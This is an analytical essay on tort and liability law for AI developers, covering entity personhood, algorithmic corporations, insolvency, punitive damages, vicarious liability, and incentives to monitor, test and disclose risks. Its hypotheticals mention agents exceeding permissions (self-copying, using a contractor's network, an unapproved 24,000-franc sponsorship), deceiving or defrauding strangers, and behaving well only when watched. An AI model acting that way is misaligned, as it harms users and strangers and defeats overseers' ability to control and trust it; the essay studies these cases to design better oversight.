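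Banteka would invert the scale, giving the most autonomous systems the narrowest legal personhood so that their developers stay liable. The essay describes this as an improvement but notes that it doesn't settle who pays when the developer is bankrupt or unknown. It also raises the concern that a model beyond anyone's control would have nothing to lose, since its developer would owe the damages. These objections are strongest where the developer can't be made to pay, and in those cases developer liability gives the developer no incentive to oversee the system under any scale.

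### The best case for entity liability

Novelli's case for entity liability, in *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context* (2023), starts from failures that come from a system's own autonomy, when nobody misused it and it met the technical standards of its day. He thinks negligence then lacks a workable standard of care, while strict liability could discourage production and still leave victims to trace the cause through a long chain of contributors. He treats personhood as a legal instrument that gives victims one identifiable party to sue, whether or not the system has a mind.

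Novelli's artificial person would hold assets, with contributions from its developers, suppliers and users. A public register would show how much money backed it. Certification would record features such as its error rate and degree of autonomy, and could help insurers set premiums. The system might add to its assets through its own work or buy its own insurance. People would remain liable for clear mistakes in programming, manufacturing or use, partly because Novelli doesn't want the scheme to encourage them to conceal malpractice.

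The scheme is far from a simple liability shield, but much would depend on the line between human mistakes and machine autonomy. Novelli admits that it may be hard to show that a failure was wholly the machine's. A developer that had skipped the audit would have a strong incentive to attribute the resulting accident to the machine's autonomy, and victims would often lack the evidence to dispute this. He would also reserve full individual personhood for the most autonomous systems, and treat even highly autonomous robots as tools if they could do little damage. The scheme therefore covers the systems whose developers most need an incentive to monitor them, but whether they have one depends on how it sets contributions and premiums.

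*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) tries to solve the separate problem of identifying the defendant. It describes a hypothetical user who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the contractor's network or on whose behalf.

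Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Its owner would give a managing AI a digital key, and that AI could give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's act, and a public registry would let victims trace that act to a human owner. This would help the phishing victims, although a deceptive agent could send its emails without valid credentials. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require A-corps for agents that deal with the public, and to penalise false credentials.

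Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to deter the AI systems themselves. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and a damages award takes away some of both. The managing AI would have a reason to avoid torts and to give authority only to agents that share its goals. They compare this to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The law may hold the company liable, but they argue it would be perverse if the law could not also punish the employee, who knows his own plans and can easily stop himself. Their argument requires only that AI systems act as though they were pursuing goals, not that they feel fear or pain.

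The judgment-proof problem applies to this kind of deterrence too. Suppose an A-corp's managing AI can earn $2 million from a shortcut that carries a 10% chance of a $100 million judgment. If the A-corp could pay in full, the shortcut would cost it $10 million on average, and the manager would avoid it. If the A-corp has only $5 million, the shortcut is profitable on average. The owner could make matters worse by withdrawing the company's money as dividends, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The threat of damages also would not deter an agent that expected to escape the courts altogether. Arbel and colleagues reply to this last concern that a lawful way to accumulate resources makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would help defend a legal order that benefits them.

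Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for owners, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They expect many business partners to avoid poorly funded A-corps, and courts to pierce the corporate veil when an A-corp has too little capital. They recognise that the first safeguard doesn't help strangers, because a pedestrian can't choose which company's vehicle hits her. The second depends on courts being more willing to hold owners liable than Mendelson found them to be. Arbel and colleagues are open to unlimited liability if experience supports it.

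Older suits against objects also give limited support for replacing the developer as defendant. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* explains that when American courts heard a case against 422 casks of wine in 1828, they did not hold the casks responsible. Suing the property let a court decide who was entitled to it when its owner was absent or unknown. An AI system with its own assets could similarly give victims something to collect when no owner appears, but that does not justify excusing a developer who can be found.

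### Three ways to restore the developer's incentive

The first is to require minimum assets. If the law made the developer put $100 million of its own money into the agent, the developer would again face the full harm and buy the audit. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can improve both care and decisions about whether to engage in a risky activity, but may exclude poorer firms whose activities are worthwhile. In the monitoring example, a developer with $30 million would choose log review under strict liability. If its agent earned $8 million before safety costs, society would gain $1 million from the release, which a $100 million requirement would prevent.

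Compulsory insurance lets such a firm operate, but Shavell finds that it tends to improve care when insurers can observe care and weaken it when they can't. Suppose the law requires $100 million of cover. An insurer that can verify monitoring might charge $10 million without monitoring, $6 million with log review and $3 million with the audit as well. The developer would then face the full social cost of each choice and buy both measures. An insurer that couldn't verify monitoring would charge every developer the same premium. A developer with $40 million in assets that would review its logs if uninsured would then save $1 million by stopping. Insurers may well find it as hard as courts do to tell whether reviewers are paying attention.

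The developer's incentive also depends on who buys the policy. If the user or the A-corp's owner pays the premium, the developer benefits from better oversight only if customers will pay more for an agent that is cheaper to insure. For better oversight to lower the premium, insurers have to distinguish between developers' models, not just between kinds of business.

The third way is to keep the developer liable for whatever the AI system can't pay. Mendelson proposes a similar rule for corporations, under which a shareholder with the capacity to control a company would owe any damages that exceed the company's assets, whether or not it had used that control. She reasons that controlling shareholders know more than small investors, have more influence over risky decisions and often take more than their share of the profits. Much of this also applies to a developer that runs its model on its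 own servers, though less so to one that has published the weights.

Mendelson acknowledges that her rule could discourage useful activities if insurance is unavailable. Applied to AI, it would also make entity liability much less financially attractive to developers. The AI system would be an additional source of money and a way to identify who was responsible, while the developer's reason to monitor would come from its own liability. Arbel and colleagues' proposal for A-corps partly does the same, because it would let victims sue anyone who negligently created a harmful system. But it would still have the usual weaknesses of negligence liability unless courts are good at recognising inadequate oversight.

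### Harms that no developer could pay for

Even a developer that remains fully liable is judgment-proof if the harm exceeds what it can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more dangerous one, which is also more profitable. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, it might escape liability by taking the precautions the larger risk calls for.

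He gives more detailed figures in a footnote. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of that harm, an advanced regime costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive regime costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. The comprehensive regime is best for society, with a total expected cost of $400 million, compared with $1.05 billion for the advanced regime and $2.01 billion for the basic one. But a strictly liable developer can lose only its $5 billion, so it chooses the basic regime, with which it expects to pay $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced regime and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

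Ramakrishnan writes that a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt both better regimes. His figures support this for the advanced regime but not for the comprehensive one. If courts required the advanced regime, the developer would spend $50 million to avoid an expected bill of $60 million. If they required the comprehensive regime, compliance would cost $200 million, so a developer that considered only its expected costs would keep the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. A negligence rule therefore helps only when due care costs less than the assets the developer expects to lose without it.

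Real companies may be more cautious than this because managers have jobs and reputations to protect, but Mendelson argues that controlling shareholders can push companies to take more risk. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence strengthens the position of a company's lawyers, because a general counsel can tell executives that better testing might save the company after a disaster, whereas under strict liability the testing would offer no legal protection. He still considers the problem severe under negligence because courts make mistakes and trials are expensive and uncertain.

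### Gambling near insolvency

Liability can also make a developer more reckless after an accident. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has caused more harm than it can pay for but has not yet lost in court. It may "gamble for resurrection" by taking further risks that could earn enough to keep it in business. For example, suppose a developer has $2 billion and expects a $3 billion judgment next year. If it operates carefully, its owners will lose everything. If it rushes a release, it has a one-in-four chance of earning $3 billion, which would leave the owners with $2 billion after the judgment. Otherwise the release earns nothing and causes another $4 billion of harm, but the owners end up no worse off than if the developer had been careful. On average, the gamble gains the owners $500 million and costs society more than $2 billion.

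Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because developers are already racing to build vastly superhuman AI, and a company in financial trouble might race faster. A negligence rule may reduce the temptation to gamble, since the company has some chance of winning its case and a second reckless decision could turn the jury against it. If the company in the example had a good enough chance of winning, the careful course would be worth more to its owners than the gamble.

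He also suggests that a legislature could make the officers and directors who make these decisions personally liable if their company caused a catastrophe after failing to hire independent experts to investigate that kind of risk, or after failing to use a precaution that a comparable developer had adopted. Their personal wealth would pay for very little of the damage, but they would still have something to lose when the company's shareholders had nothing more to lose.

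### Punitive damages for near-catastrophes

Weil proposes instead that developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Courts ordinarily award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Under his proposal, they could award them without malice or recklessness when an AI system causes a harm that its developer can pay for, and the incident shows there was a risk of a harm too large to pay for or insure. The extra damages would reflect the larger harm that might have happened.

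Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but bankruptcy limits the developer's expected loss to $5 million, so it can ignore the other $995 million. The same flaw in its oversight has a 50% chance each year of causing a smaller accident with $10 million of damage. Adding $1.99 billion in punitive damages to each smaller accident would make the developer bear that $995 million on average. A safeguard that halved both risks would then save the developer about $500 million a year on average, up from about $5 million without the punitive damages.

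Courts might resist the punitive award in this example because it is 199 times the compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards with more than a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. A legislature might avoid some of this difficulty by setting in advance a charge that developers pay to the state for dangerous risks, though courts could still treat the charge as a punishment.

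Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a tenfold error would change the award tenfold. But a regulator or insurer would need the same estimate. Under ordinary damages, most of the catastrophic risk in effect counts as zero, so even a very cautious estimate could bring the developer's incentive closer to the right level.

The objection that catastrophes may not give useful warnings is harder to answer. If smaller accidents had only a 10% chance of happening each year, the punitive award would have to be $9.95 billion, twice what the developer owns, so the developer would again be judgment-proof. If the dangerous behaviour appeared only in a disaster, courts would have no earlier case in which to award punitive damages. A developer might also fix the minor failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger risk. To address this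 last problem, Weil proposes concentrating punitive damages on accidents that the most effective precautions against catastrophe would also have helped prevent, but courts would need to understand the failure well enough to identify those precautions.

Compulsory insurance or pooled liability among developers could make more money available for damages, but neither could cover a trillion-dollar loss in full. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harms or to employ independent auditors, but he doubts that any such change would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. Because highly dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge, he now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is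 hurt, with independent experts or officials checking their work.

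## Economic models of liability for another's acts

The main economic argument for vicarious liability also starts from a wrongdoer who can't pay. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, surveys this work, much of it by Lewis Kornhauser and Alan Sykes in the early 1980s. If employer and employee could both pay, and could bargain easily, it would hardly matter which of them was liable, because they could divide the cost in the employment contract. Suppose, however, that a delivery driver with $20,000 in savings causes $500,000 of injuries. If only the driver is liable, the accident costs the driver $20,000 and costs the employer at most a slightly higher wage for risky work. If the employer owes the $500,000, it has reason to check driving records, train its drivers and set schedules that leave time to drive safely.

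Employers often know more than their staff about the risks of the job, and they can judge an employee's work more accurately than a court can. A victim may be sure that someone at a company was careless without being able to find out who. If the employer is liable, its prices have to cover the harm, so customers buy less of a dangerous service.

The case for vicarious liability is weaker when the employer can't observe or control the work. Sykes points out that it may even reduce safety in this situation, because it relieves the person who could have been more careful. Kraakman concludes that when monitoring is impossible, the only remaining justification is the effect on activity levels.

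### From employees to models

Part of this argument applies better to an AI model than to any employee. The model owns nothing, so under current law a judgment against it would neither pay the victim nor deter anyone. The developer selects the training data, trains the model and can monitor it if it runs on the developer's servers. The developer can also change the model's dispositions directly, which no employer can do to a driver. But employers rely heavily on pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal, and none of these has an obvious equivalent for a model.

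There are also two candidates for employer, the user who assigns the task and the developer who built the system. In an example from *Operational Agency*, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Copyright law imposes vicarious liability only on someone with the right and ability to supervise the infringer, and the user of a highly autonomous system may have no such ability. Under the economic argument, liability would fall on whoever has more control, which is usually the developer when it hosts the model. Once a developer has published the model's weights, liability can't make it monitor copies it can't see, though the prospect of liability might make developers more reluctant to publish weights.

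### When monitoring raises the bill

The earlier monitoring example, in which strict liability led a solvent developer to review its logs, assumed that victims would trace every harm to the developer. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that when some wrongs would otherwise go undetected, monitoring lowers a firm's expected liability by preventing some wrongs but raises it by producing evidence about those that still happen. Arlen was writing about corporate crime, but Kraakman extends the point to any tort that is hard to detect without the firm's help.

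Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' telephone calls. The recordings discourage fraud, but the authorities can also use them against the firm. When the government investigated the trading firm Princeton Newport, it used the firm's own trading records and tapes of its traders' calls.

Suppose a developer's agents cause 100 harms a year, each costing a stranger $1 million. Without monitoring, victims trace 20% of the harms to the developer, which pays $20 million in damages. A monitoring programme would cost $2 million and reduce the number of harms to 60, but its records would let victims trace 80% of them. The developer would then pay $48 million in damages and $2 million for monitoring, or $50 million in total. Monitoring would reduce the total cost to society from $100 million to $62 million, but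 the developer doesn't monitor because it would pay $30 million more.

Raising damages makes this worse. If courts tripled them, the developer would pay $60 million without monitoring and $146 million with it. In general, if N is the number of harms, p the share that victims trace, h the damages for each and M the cost of monitoring, a strictly liable firm monitors only if

p₀N₀h − p₁N₁h > M,

where 0 marks the values without monitoring and 1 the values with it. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer would monitor only if doing so left the traced share below 30%.

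The problem is therefore greatest for harms that victims can seldom trace on their own. If they could already trace 60% of the harms, the developer would pay $60 million without monitoring and $50 million with it, so it would monitor. Phishing seems to be one of the hard-to-trace harms, since many victims would never learn that an AI system was involved. A family that finds a chatbot's messages on a relative's phone needs the developer's records much less. Developers that host their models may also keep usage logs for other reasons, and reviewing those logs would then add less new evidence than the example assumes.

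The effect also differs between kinds of oversight. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish policing measures, which make wrongs more likely to be detected, from preventive measures, which make wrongs harder or less rewarding without affecting detection. They find that strict liability generally works well for preventive measures. A developer that blocks bulk email or requires a person's approval reduces its liability without creating much evidence against itself. Reading logs creates more of this evidence. Interpreting the model's internal activity may show the developer how to fix a flaw, but may also leave a report describing it.

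### Making monitoring worth paying for

The obvious remedy is to make liability depend partly on whether the firm monitored. The table compares the firm's costs under several rules in the same example, in millions of dollars. Each amount in the second column of figures includes the $2 million cost of monitoring.

| Rule | Bill without monitoring | Bill with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability, 1 per traced harm | 20 | 50 |
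| The same, but victims can't use monitoring records | 20 | 14 |
| Liability only for failing to monitor | 20 | 2 |
| 5 per traced harm, reduced to 1.25 for a firm that monitors and reports | 100 | 62 |
| Cost to society | 100 | 62 |

Keeping monitoring records out of court is the cheapest way to reverse the developer's choice. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had some privilege of this kind for environmental audits. But in the example, such a privilege leaves 48 of the 60 remaining victims without compensation, including 36 who could have used those records to trace the developer. Arlen and Kraakman also object that a privilege keeps evidence from those who would punish individual wrongdoers. They consider a narrower immunity that would shield only the firm, but doubt that firms would trust the authorities to ignore what they had learned.

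A developer that is liable only if it fails to monitor has a strong incentive to monitor, but it ignores the $60 million of harm that remains even with monitoring. If the agents earned it $50 million a year, it would keep $48 million after paying for monitoring and go on selling them, although they cost society $62 million.

Arlen and Kraakman prefer a composite regime, which combines a duty to monitor with strict liability for any remaining harm. A firm that neglected its duty pays the harm divided by the low chance of detection without monitoring, here $1 million divided by 0.2, or $5 million for each traced harm. A firm that monitored, investigated and reported pays the harm divided by the higher chance of detection, here $1 million divided by 0.8, or $1.25 million. The expected payment for each harm then equals its cost to society in both cases, so the developer monitors, takes the right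 preventive measures and stops selling agents that do more harm than good.

Smaller adjustments to ordinary damages can also make monitoring the cheaper choice. Adding a penalty of more than $1.5 million for each traced harm would be enough, as would discounting damages by more than 62.5% for developers that monitor. The discount would undercompensate victims unless a fund or the state made up the difference.

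A developer needs a stronger incentive to report harm than to monitor for it. Suppose its reviewers find a harm that outsiders would otherwise trace to the developer only one time in five. If the developer reports the harm, it pays $1.25 million. If it says nothing, it has a one-in-five chance of paying $5 million, an expected cost of $1 million, so silence is cheaper. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the penalty for an unreported harm exceeds $6.25 million.

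Arlen and Kraakman add that employees may not believe a firm's threat to monitor them, because once the threat has deterred them, the firm can save money by not monitoring. This problem matters less for an AI model if log review works by letting the developer stop or retrain the model rather than by deterring it. It would still matter for a model that behaved well only when it expected someone to check.

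American law has moved in this direction. The federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, adopted in 1991, reduce the penalty for firms that have carried out certain compliance duties. Arlen and Kraakman approve of the composite form but conclude that the guidelines don't create the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. *Organizational Misconduct* describes a broader shift from strict vicarious liability to liability for lack of due care, in which courts and agencies typically ask whether a firm had internal compliance structures. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts can assess a tape recorder more easily than the effort of the people listening to the tapes. A developer could pass a test for compliance structures with a department that accomplished little.

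Some economists would not impose the duty at all. Kraakman reports Fischel and Sykes's objection that courts will misjudge some firms' compliance and so raise total liability above the harm. He replies that lawmakers could lower the strict part of the liability to compensate. Insolvency is harder to fix. A developer with $40 million would lose everything under the composite regime whether it monitored or not, so the threat of a $100 million bill would give it no reason to monitor. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7% of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm. They suggest that the government inspect such firms' monitoring programmes and penalise defects before any wrong comes to light.

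### Judging the model instead of the developer

Vicarious liability, like that in Rhode Island's SB 358, applies only if the agent itself did something wrong. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should instead ask whether the developer behaved reasonably in releasing and supervising the model.

Ramakrishnan's first objection concerns the scope of employment. Fraud unrelated to the agent's task probably falls outside it, so the developer may owe nothing for the behaviour that departs furthest from instructions, which is some of the behaviour that is most important for oversight to catch. The gap in liability is wider when a developer releases its model's weights. Ramakrishnan compares such a developer to a charity that gives a young person job training. If the trainee later commits a tort while working for someone else, nobody would call the trainee the charity's agent. Yet he thinks it plausible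 that victims should have a claim against a developer that published a model without taking any care to train it against harmful answers.

Even when the developer hosts the model, the rule can encourage the wrong precaution. Ramakrishnan considers a model with a dangerous cyber ability. The developer can train it to refuse suspicious requests, or it can check users' identities and give verified users a version that helps readily. If liability depends only on whether the model was negligent, the developer has some reason to choose refusals, even where identity checks would work as well or better.

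For example, suppose refusals leave 30 successful attacks a year and identity checks leave 10, each causing $1 million of harm. With refusals, the 30 attackers deceive the model with stories that would have fooled a careful person, so the model isn't negligent and the developer owes nothing. With identity checks, the 10 attackers get help despite clear signs of bad intent, so the developer owes $10 million. The developer saves $10 million by choosing refusals, which allow three times as many attacks. Ordinary negligence claims would counteract this if the 30 victims could also sue over the missing identity checks and expected to recover more than a third of their losses. Ramakrishnan's point is therefore a stronger argument against relying on vicarious liability alone than against adding it to negligence.

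Another of his examples involves two chatbots from the same developer. A user shows signs of being suicidal while talking to the first, which keeps the conversation in its memory. A week later the user asks the second about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second model had no warning and may not have been negligent, so the developer is less exposed than if the first had answered. Such a rule would give the developer a reason not to share warnings between its models, although sharing them would be an obvious safety measure.

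Courts may also be unable to say what a careful model would have done. Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty with intentional wrongs, such as hiring a hitman. But when a model produces a mistaken diagnosis, a court may find no intelligible reasoning to assess. Some scholars would compare its error rate with that of human doctors, but once most doctors use the model, its errors become the profession's errors, so it can never fall below the standard. For a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down, there may be no comparable group of people. To compare it with other AI systems, courts would have to decide whether to match architecture, computing power, type of task or surrounding software. A developer facing an unsettled standard can't tell how much care will protect it from liability, and could spend too little or too much.

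### Fraud and emotional harm

Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has a significant advantage over negligence, because it can cover kinds of harm that negligence law usually does not. The phishing case has already shown that a careless developer may owe strangers no duty to protect them from purely financial loss. If a chatbot draws a child into sexualised conversations and causes severe distress, the child usually has no negligence claim either, because the law allows claims for emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, such as when someone witnesses the negligent killing of a close relative. Ramakrishnan also imagines a shop's security agent that locks in an innocent customer. Negligence law would generally not help that customer, because courts have generally protected people against false imprisonment only when it is intentional.

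In these cases a developer is not liable in negligence even if it was careless, so the threat of negligence claims gives it no reason to monitor the agent. Vicarious liability would give it a reason, because the developer would be liable for the agent's conduct, which would be an intentional tort if a person had done it.

Ramakrishnan instead proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to create and release agents that behave in ways that would be intentional torts or crimes if done by a human. He rejects broader duties. A general duty not to cause severe distress might make a developer liable for retiring a model to which its users had become attached, and a general duty not to enable fraud could make a programming teacher liable for a student's fraud. The closest precedent he cites is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let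 a negligent-supervision claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders. The bank knew, or should have known, that this employee was a risk. Ramakrishnan argues that developers are on similar notice, since researchers have observed deception in tests of frontier models.

His duty could also reach a testing company that missed the model's tendency to defraud people, or a supplier of bad training data, though neither is plausibly the model's employer. Unlike vicarious liability, it would leave victims to bear losses that occur despite a developer's care. On Arlen and Kraakman's analysis, a fault-based duty better encourages log review, provided courts can recognise adequate review, while strict liability is better for constraints and activity levels, so neither rule alone gives the developer the right incentives for both.

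### Defences of the agency analogy

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues that agency suits AI better than rival analogies, including products, and uses it to support strict liability for AI accidents. Basing that position on a proposal by Polinsky and Shavell would avoid several of Ramakrishnan's objections. As Kraakman describes it, the proposal would make firms strictly liable for the harms of their operations even when no employee was negligent. Applied to AI, it would mean that courts did not have to define how a careful model behaves, and the developer choosing between refusals and identity checks would pay for the harm from every attack that still occurred, whichever it chose. But it amounts to strict developer liability under another name, with the drawbacks for useful general-purpose models already discussed, and victims would still need the developer's records to trace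 many harms.

Whether an AI system can have intentions matters less than it might seem. Ramakrishnan cites Ayres and Balkin for doubts that it can, but replies that an agent that can pursue goals has intentions in the sense the law requires, whether or not it is conscious. Gervais and Nay take a similar view. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they point out that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds.

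*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) would keep parts of the analogy but apply them to separate steps of an interaction. If a person uses the system as a simple tool, ordinary product law applies. If the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao treats the agent like an independent contractor, because a client is generally not liable for a contractor's methods. If the person relies on the system's advice, responsibility depends on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty and sources. If the agent abandons the person's goal for one of its own, Yao compares it to an employee on a frolic, the legal term for a substantial departure from the job.

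One of Yao's cases comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The payment was a means to the goal he had set, so Yao applies the contractor rule. Heyneman hadn't approved the means, and liability may fall on the developer or deployer for allowing large commitments without setting a spending limit or requiring confirmation.

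Yao's approach reverses the usual effect of the contractor and frolic doctrines for the developer. An ordinary contractor pays for its own torts, but an AI system has no assets, so Yao passes the liability to whoever equipped it. A frolic normally frees the employer from liability. Yao uses it to free the user but leaves the developer strictly liable for a defective design, whereas Ramakrishnan treats the developer as a possible employer and sees a gap in liability. They differ because Yao relies on product liability law, which is hard to apply to software and to models that nobody has sold.

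The most useful part of Yao's proposal for oversight concerns evidence. Yao would require developers or deployers to keep tamper-evident logs, and would let courts respond to missing or selective records by treating them as evidence of a defective design or by shifting the burden of proof. This would discourage them from remaining ignorant, much as Arlen and Kraakman's penalty does. The proposal also rewards confirmation before high-risk actions and periodic checks that an agent is still pursuing its user's goal, though Yao acknowledges that users may start approving everything out of habit. The proposal provides less incentive to work on interpretability. Yao considers research on models' internal activity too immature to serve as evidence in tort cases, so a developer could meet the standard without knowing why its agent had gone wrong.

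## Whether liability rewards or punishes finding out about risks

A developer that investigates why its agent went wrong may be better able to prevent the next failure, but a victim's lawyer could use the findings against it in court. Few other precautions have this drawback. A spending limit prevents some losses directly and reveals little about what the company knew. Testing and interpretability research produce knowledge, which reduces harm only if the developer acts on it, for example by retraining the model or delaying its release. The same knowledge may show that the model caused an injury and that the developer had reason to expect it.

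Arlen showed that monitoring records create a similar problem. But developers usually test a model before anyone is hurt, so the results also show what they knew when they decided to release it.

### Deciding whether to test

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analysed how liability rules affect an injurer's decision whether to investigate a risk. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) extended the analysis to injurers that can buy insurance. In the model, an activity is either safe or dangerous, and the injurer doesn't know which unless it investigates. Knowing lets the injurer match its care to the risk.

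In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new agent has a hidden tendency to defraud strangers. An agent with the tendency would cause $40 million of expected harm in a year, or $10 million with a safeguard that costs $5 million. An agent without it would cause none. A $1 million test would show whether the agent has the tendency. Without the test, the safeguard isn't worth buying, because it would prevent only $3 million of harm on average. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

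| Developer's choice | Cost to society | Bill: strict liability | Bill: negligence, courts consider only what the developer knew | Bill: negligence, courts require the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, no safeguard | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| No test, safeguard anyway | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Test, safeguard only if needed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A strictly liable developer pays for the test because its costs are the same as society's. Under negligence, a developer that doesn't test avoids liability if the court asks only whether it acted reasonably given what it knew, because the safeguard wasn't worth its price at the odds known at the time. Testing would then cost the developer $1.5 million on average and gain it nothing. If the court instead treats the failure to test as negligent, testing saves the developer $2.5 million.

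That saving is larger than the $1.5 million society gains, so negligence can also lead to too much testing. If the test cost $3 million, it would raise the total cost to society from $4 million to $4.5 million. A developer would still buy it if courts insisted on it, because its own costs would fall from $4 million to $3.5 million. Kaplow and Shavell, whose work Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise, likewise concluded that negligence can give injurers too strong an incentive to learn about risks, because those that then take due care escape all liability.

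Even a court that considers only what the developer actually knew doesn't always reward ignorance. If the safeguard cost $2 million, it would be worth installing on every untested agent, so a court would expect the developer to install it. Testing would then reduce the developer's expected costs from $2 million to $1.2 million, because nine times out of ten the test would show that the safeguard was unnecessary. Courts could therefore encourage testing by requiring expensive precautions from developers that haven't tested.

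Insurance complicates the result for strict liability. A firm that dislikes risk may prefer not to know whether its activity is dangerous, because a bad finding would raise its costs, while an uninformed firm can pay a premium based on average risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that the prospect of a bad finding can outweigh the benefit of choosing better precautions. They also describe an insurance policy that solves the problem by charging everyone the same premium and giving a rebate to firms that investigate and then take the extra care that a bad finding calls for. The rebate works only if the insurer can observe that care. The fear of a bad finding probably matters more to a small start-up than to a developer that could absorb the cost.

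### Telling customers about the results

Developers also test their models to reassure buyers. Polinsky and Shavell compared a rule that makes firms disclose what they learn with one that lets them choose, in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). Under the voluntary rule, firms publish good results and hide bad ones. Customers are somewhat suspicious of a firm that discloses nothing, but they can't tell whether it found a danger or never tested for one.

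For example, a developer might earn $13 million after publishing a good result and $8 million after publishing a bad one, with equal odds. If disclosure is mandatory, it earns $10 million without testing, so a test raises its expected earnings by only $0.5 million. If disclosure is voluntary, it can hide a bad result and earn $9.5 million, the same as a firm that never tested, so a test raises its expected earnings by $1.75 million. If the test costs $1 million, the developer would test only under the voluntary rule.

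Polinsky and Shavell find that either disclosure rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes existing knowledge more useful but leads firms to acquire less of it. The same is true under negligence, since customers bear the harm that remains when firms take due care. Under strict liability, the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference in their model. Customers expect full compensation, so they don't need to know the risk, and the firm includes the cost of compensation in its price. These results concern harm to buyers. The phishing victims are not buyers, so their losses affect what customers will pay only if liability makes the developer take those losses into account.

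### Why a firm might choose ignorance

Strict liability encourages testing in Shavell's model partly because every victim can prove what caused the injury. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American law creates the opposite incentive when victims can't. A person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce scientific evidence that the chemical can cause cancer. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, but if it finds a danger, it has supplied the evidence victims need. It can generally avoid liability by doing no research, because victims and government programmes seldom do any. Even an exemplary testing programme doesn't reliably protect the manufacturer from suits.

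Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) similarly found that the most basic safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals. These gaps are consistent with the argument, but they can't show how much of the ignorance was due to liability. Wagner also blames markets and regulators, and a manufacturer that faced no lawsuits would still save money by not testing.

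The effect appears in the fraud example if victims could trace only 20% of the harm to an untested agent, but 80% once a test report existed. A strictly liable developer that didn't test would expect to pay $0.8 million in damages. If it tested, it would pay $1.5 million for the test and any safeguard, plus $0.8 million in expected damages, for a total of $2.3 million, so it would not test. A negligence rule that required the test would not lead it to test either, because complying would cost $1.5 million and ignoring the requirement only $0.8 million.

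Wagner notes that causation is easier to prove when harm appears immediately or is so unusual that it points to one product. Self-harm that follows a recorded chatbot conversation is closer to that kind of harm, while harm from anonymous phishing is closer to harm from the chemicals, where causation is harder to prove. Hacked companies face similar incentives, and their lawyers often control the investigation to keep its findings confidential. Online services once faced them too, after a court treated Prodigy's moderation of its message boards as a reason to hold it liable.

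Ramakrishnan expects the problem to be especially serious in AI. Regulators can demand tests from drug and car makers, but he sees no comparable regime for AI developers. A record of known risks also exposes a company to punitive damages and may lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. In the fraud example, if juries doubled the award because the developer had known about the tendency, the strictly liable developer's bill after testing would rise from $2.3 million to $3.1 million.

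Negligence gives developers a stronger reason than strict liability does to avoid creating evidence of fault, because that evidence can decide whether they pay anything. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability might partly solve this problem, though punitive damages would still depend on what the developer knew. But he argues that strict liability makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the company, because even a careful developer can defend itself only by disputing causation. The fraud example supports his argument. Under strict liability, the developer tests only if victims could trace more than 57.5% of the harm from an untested agent. Under a negligence rule that requires the test, the threshold is 37.5%, because a developer that tests and installs any needed safeguard owes nothing even if victims can prove causation.

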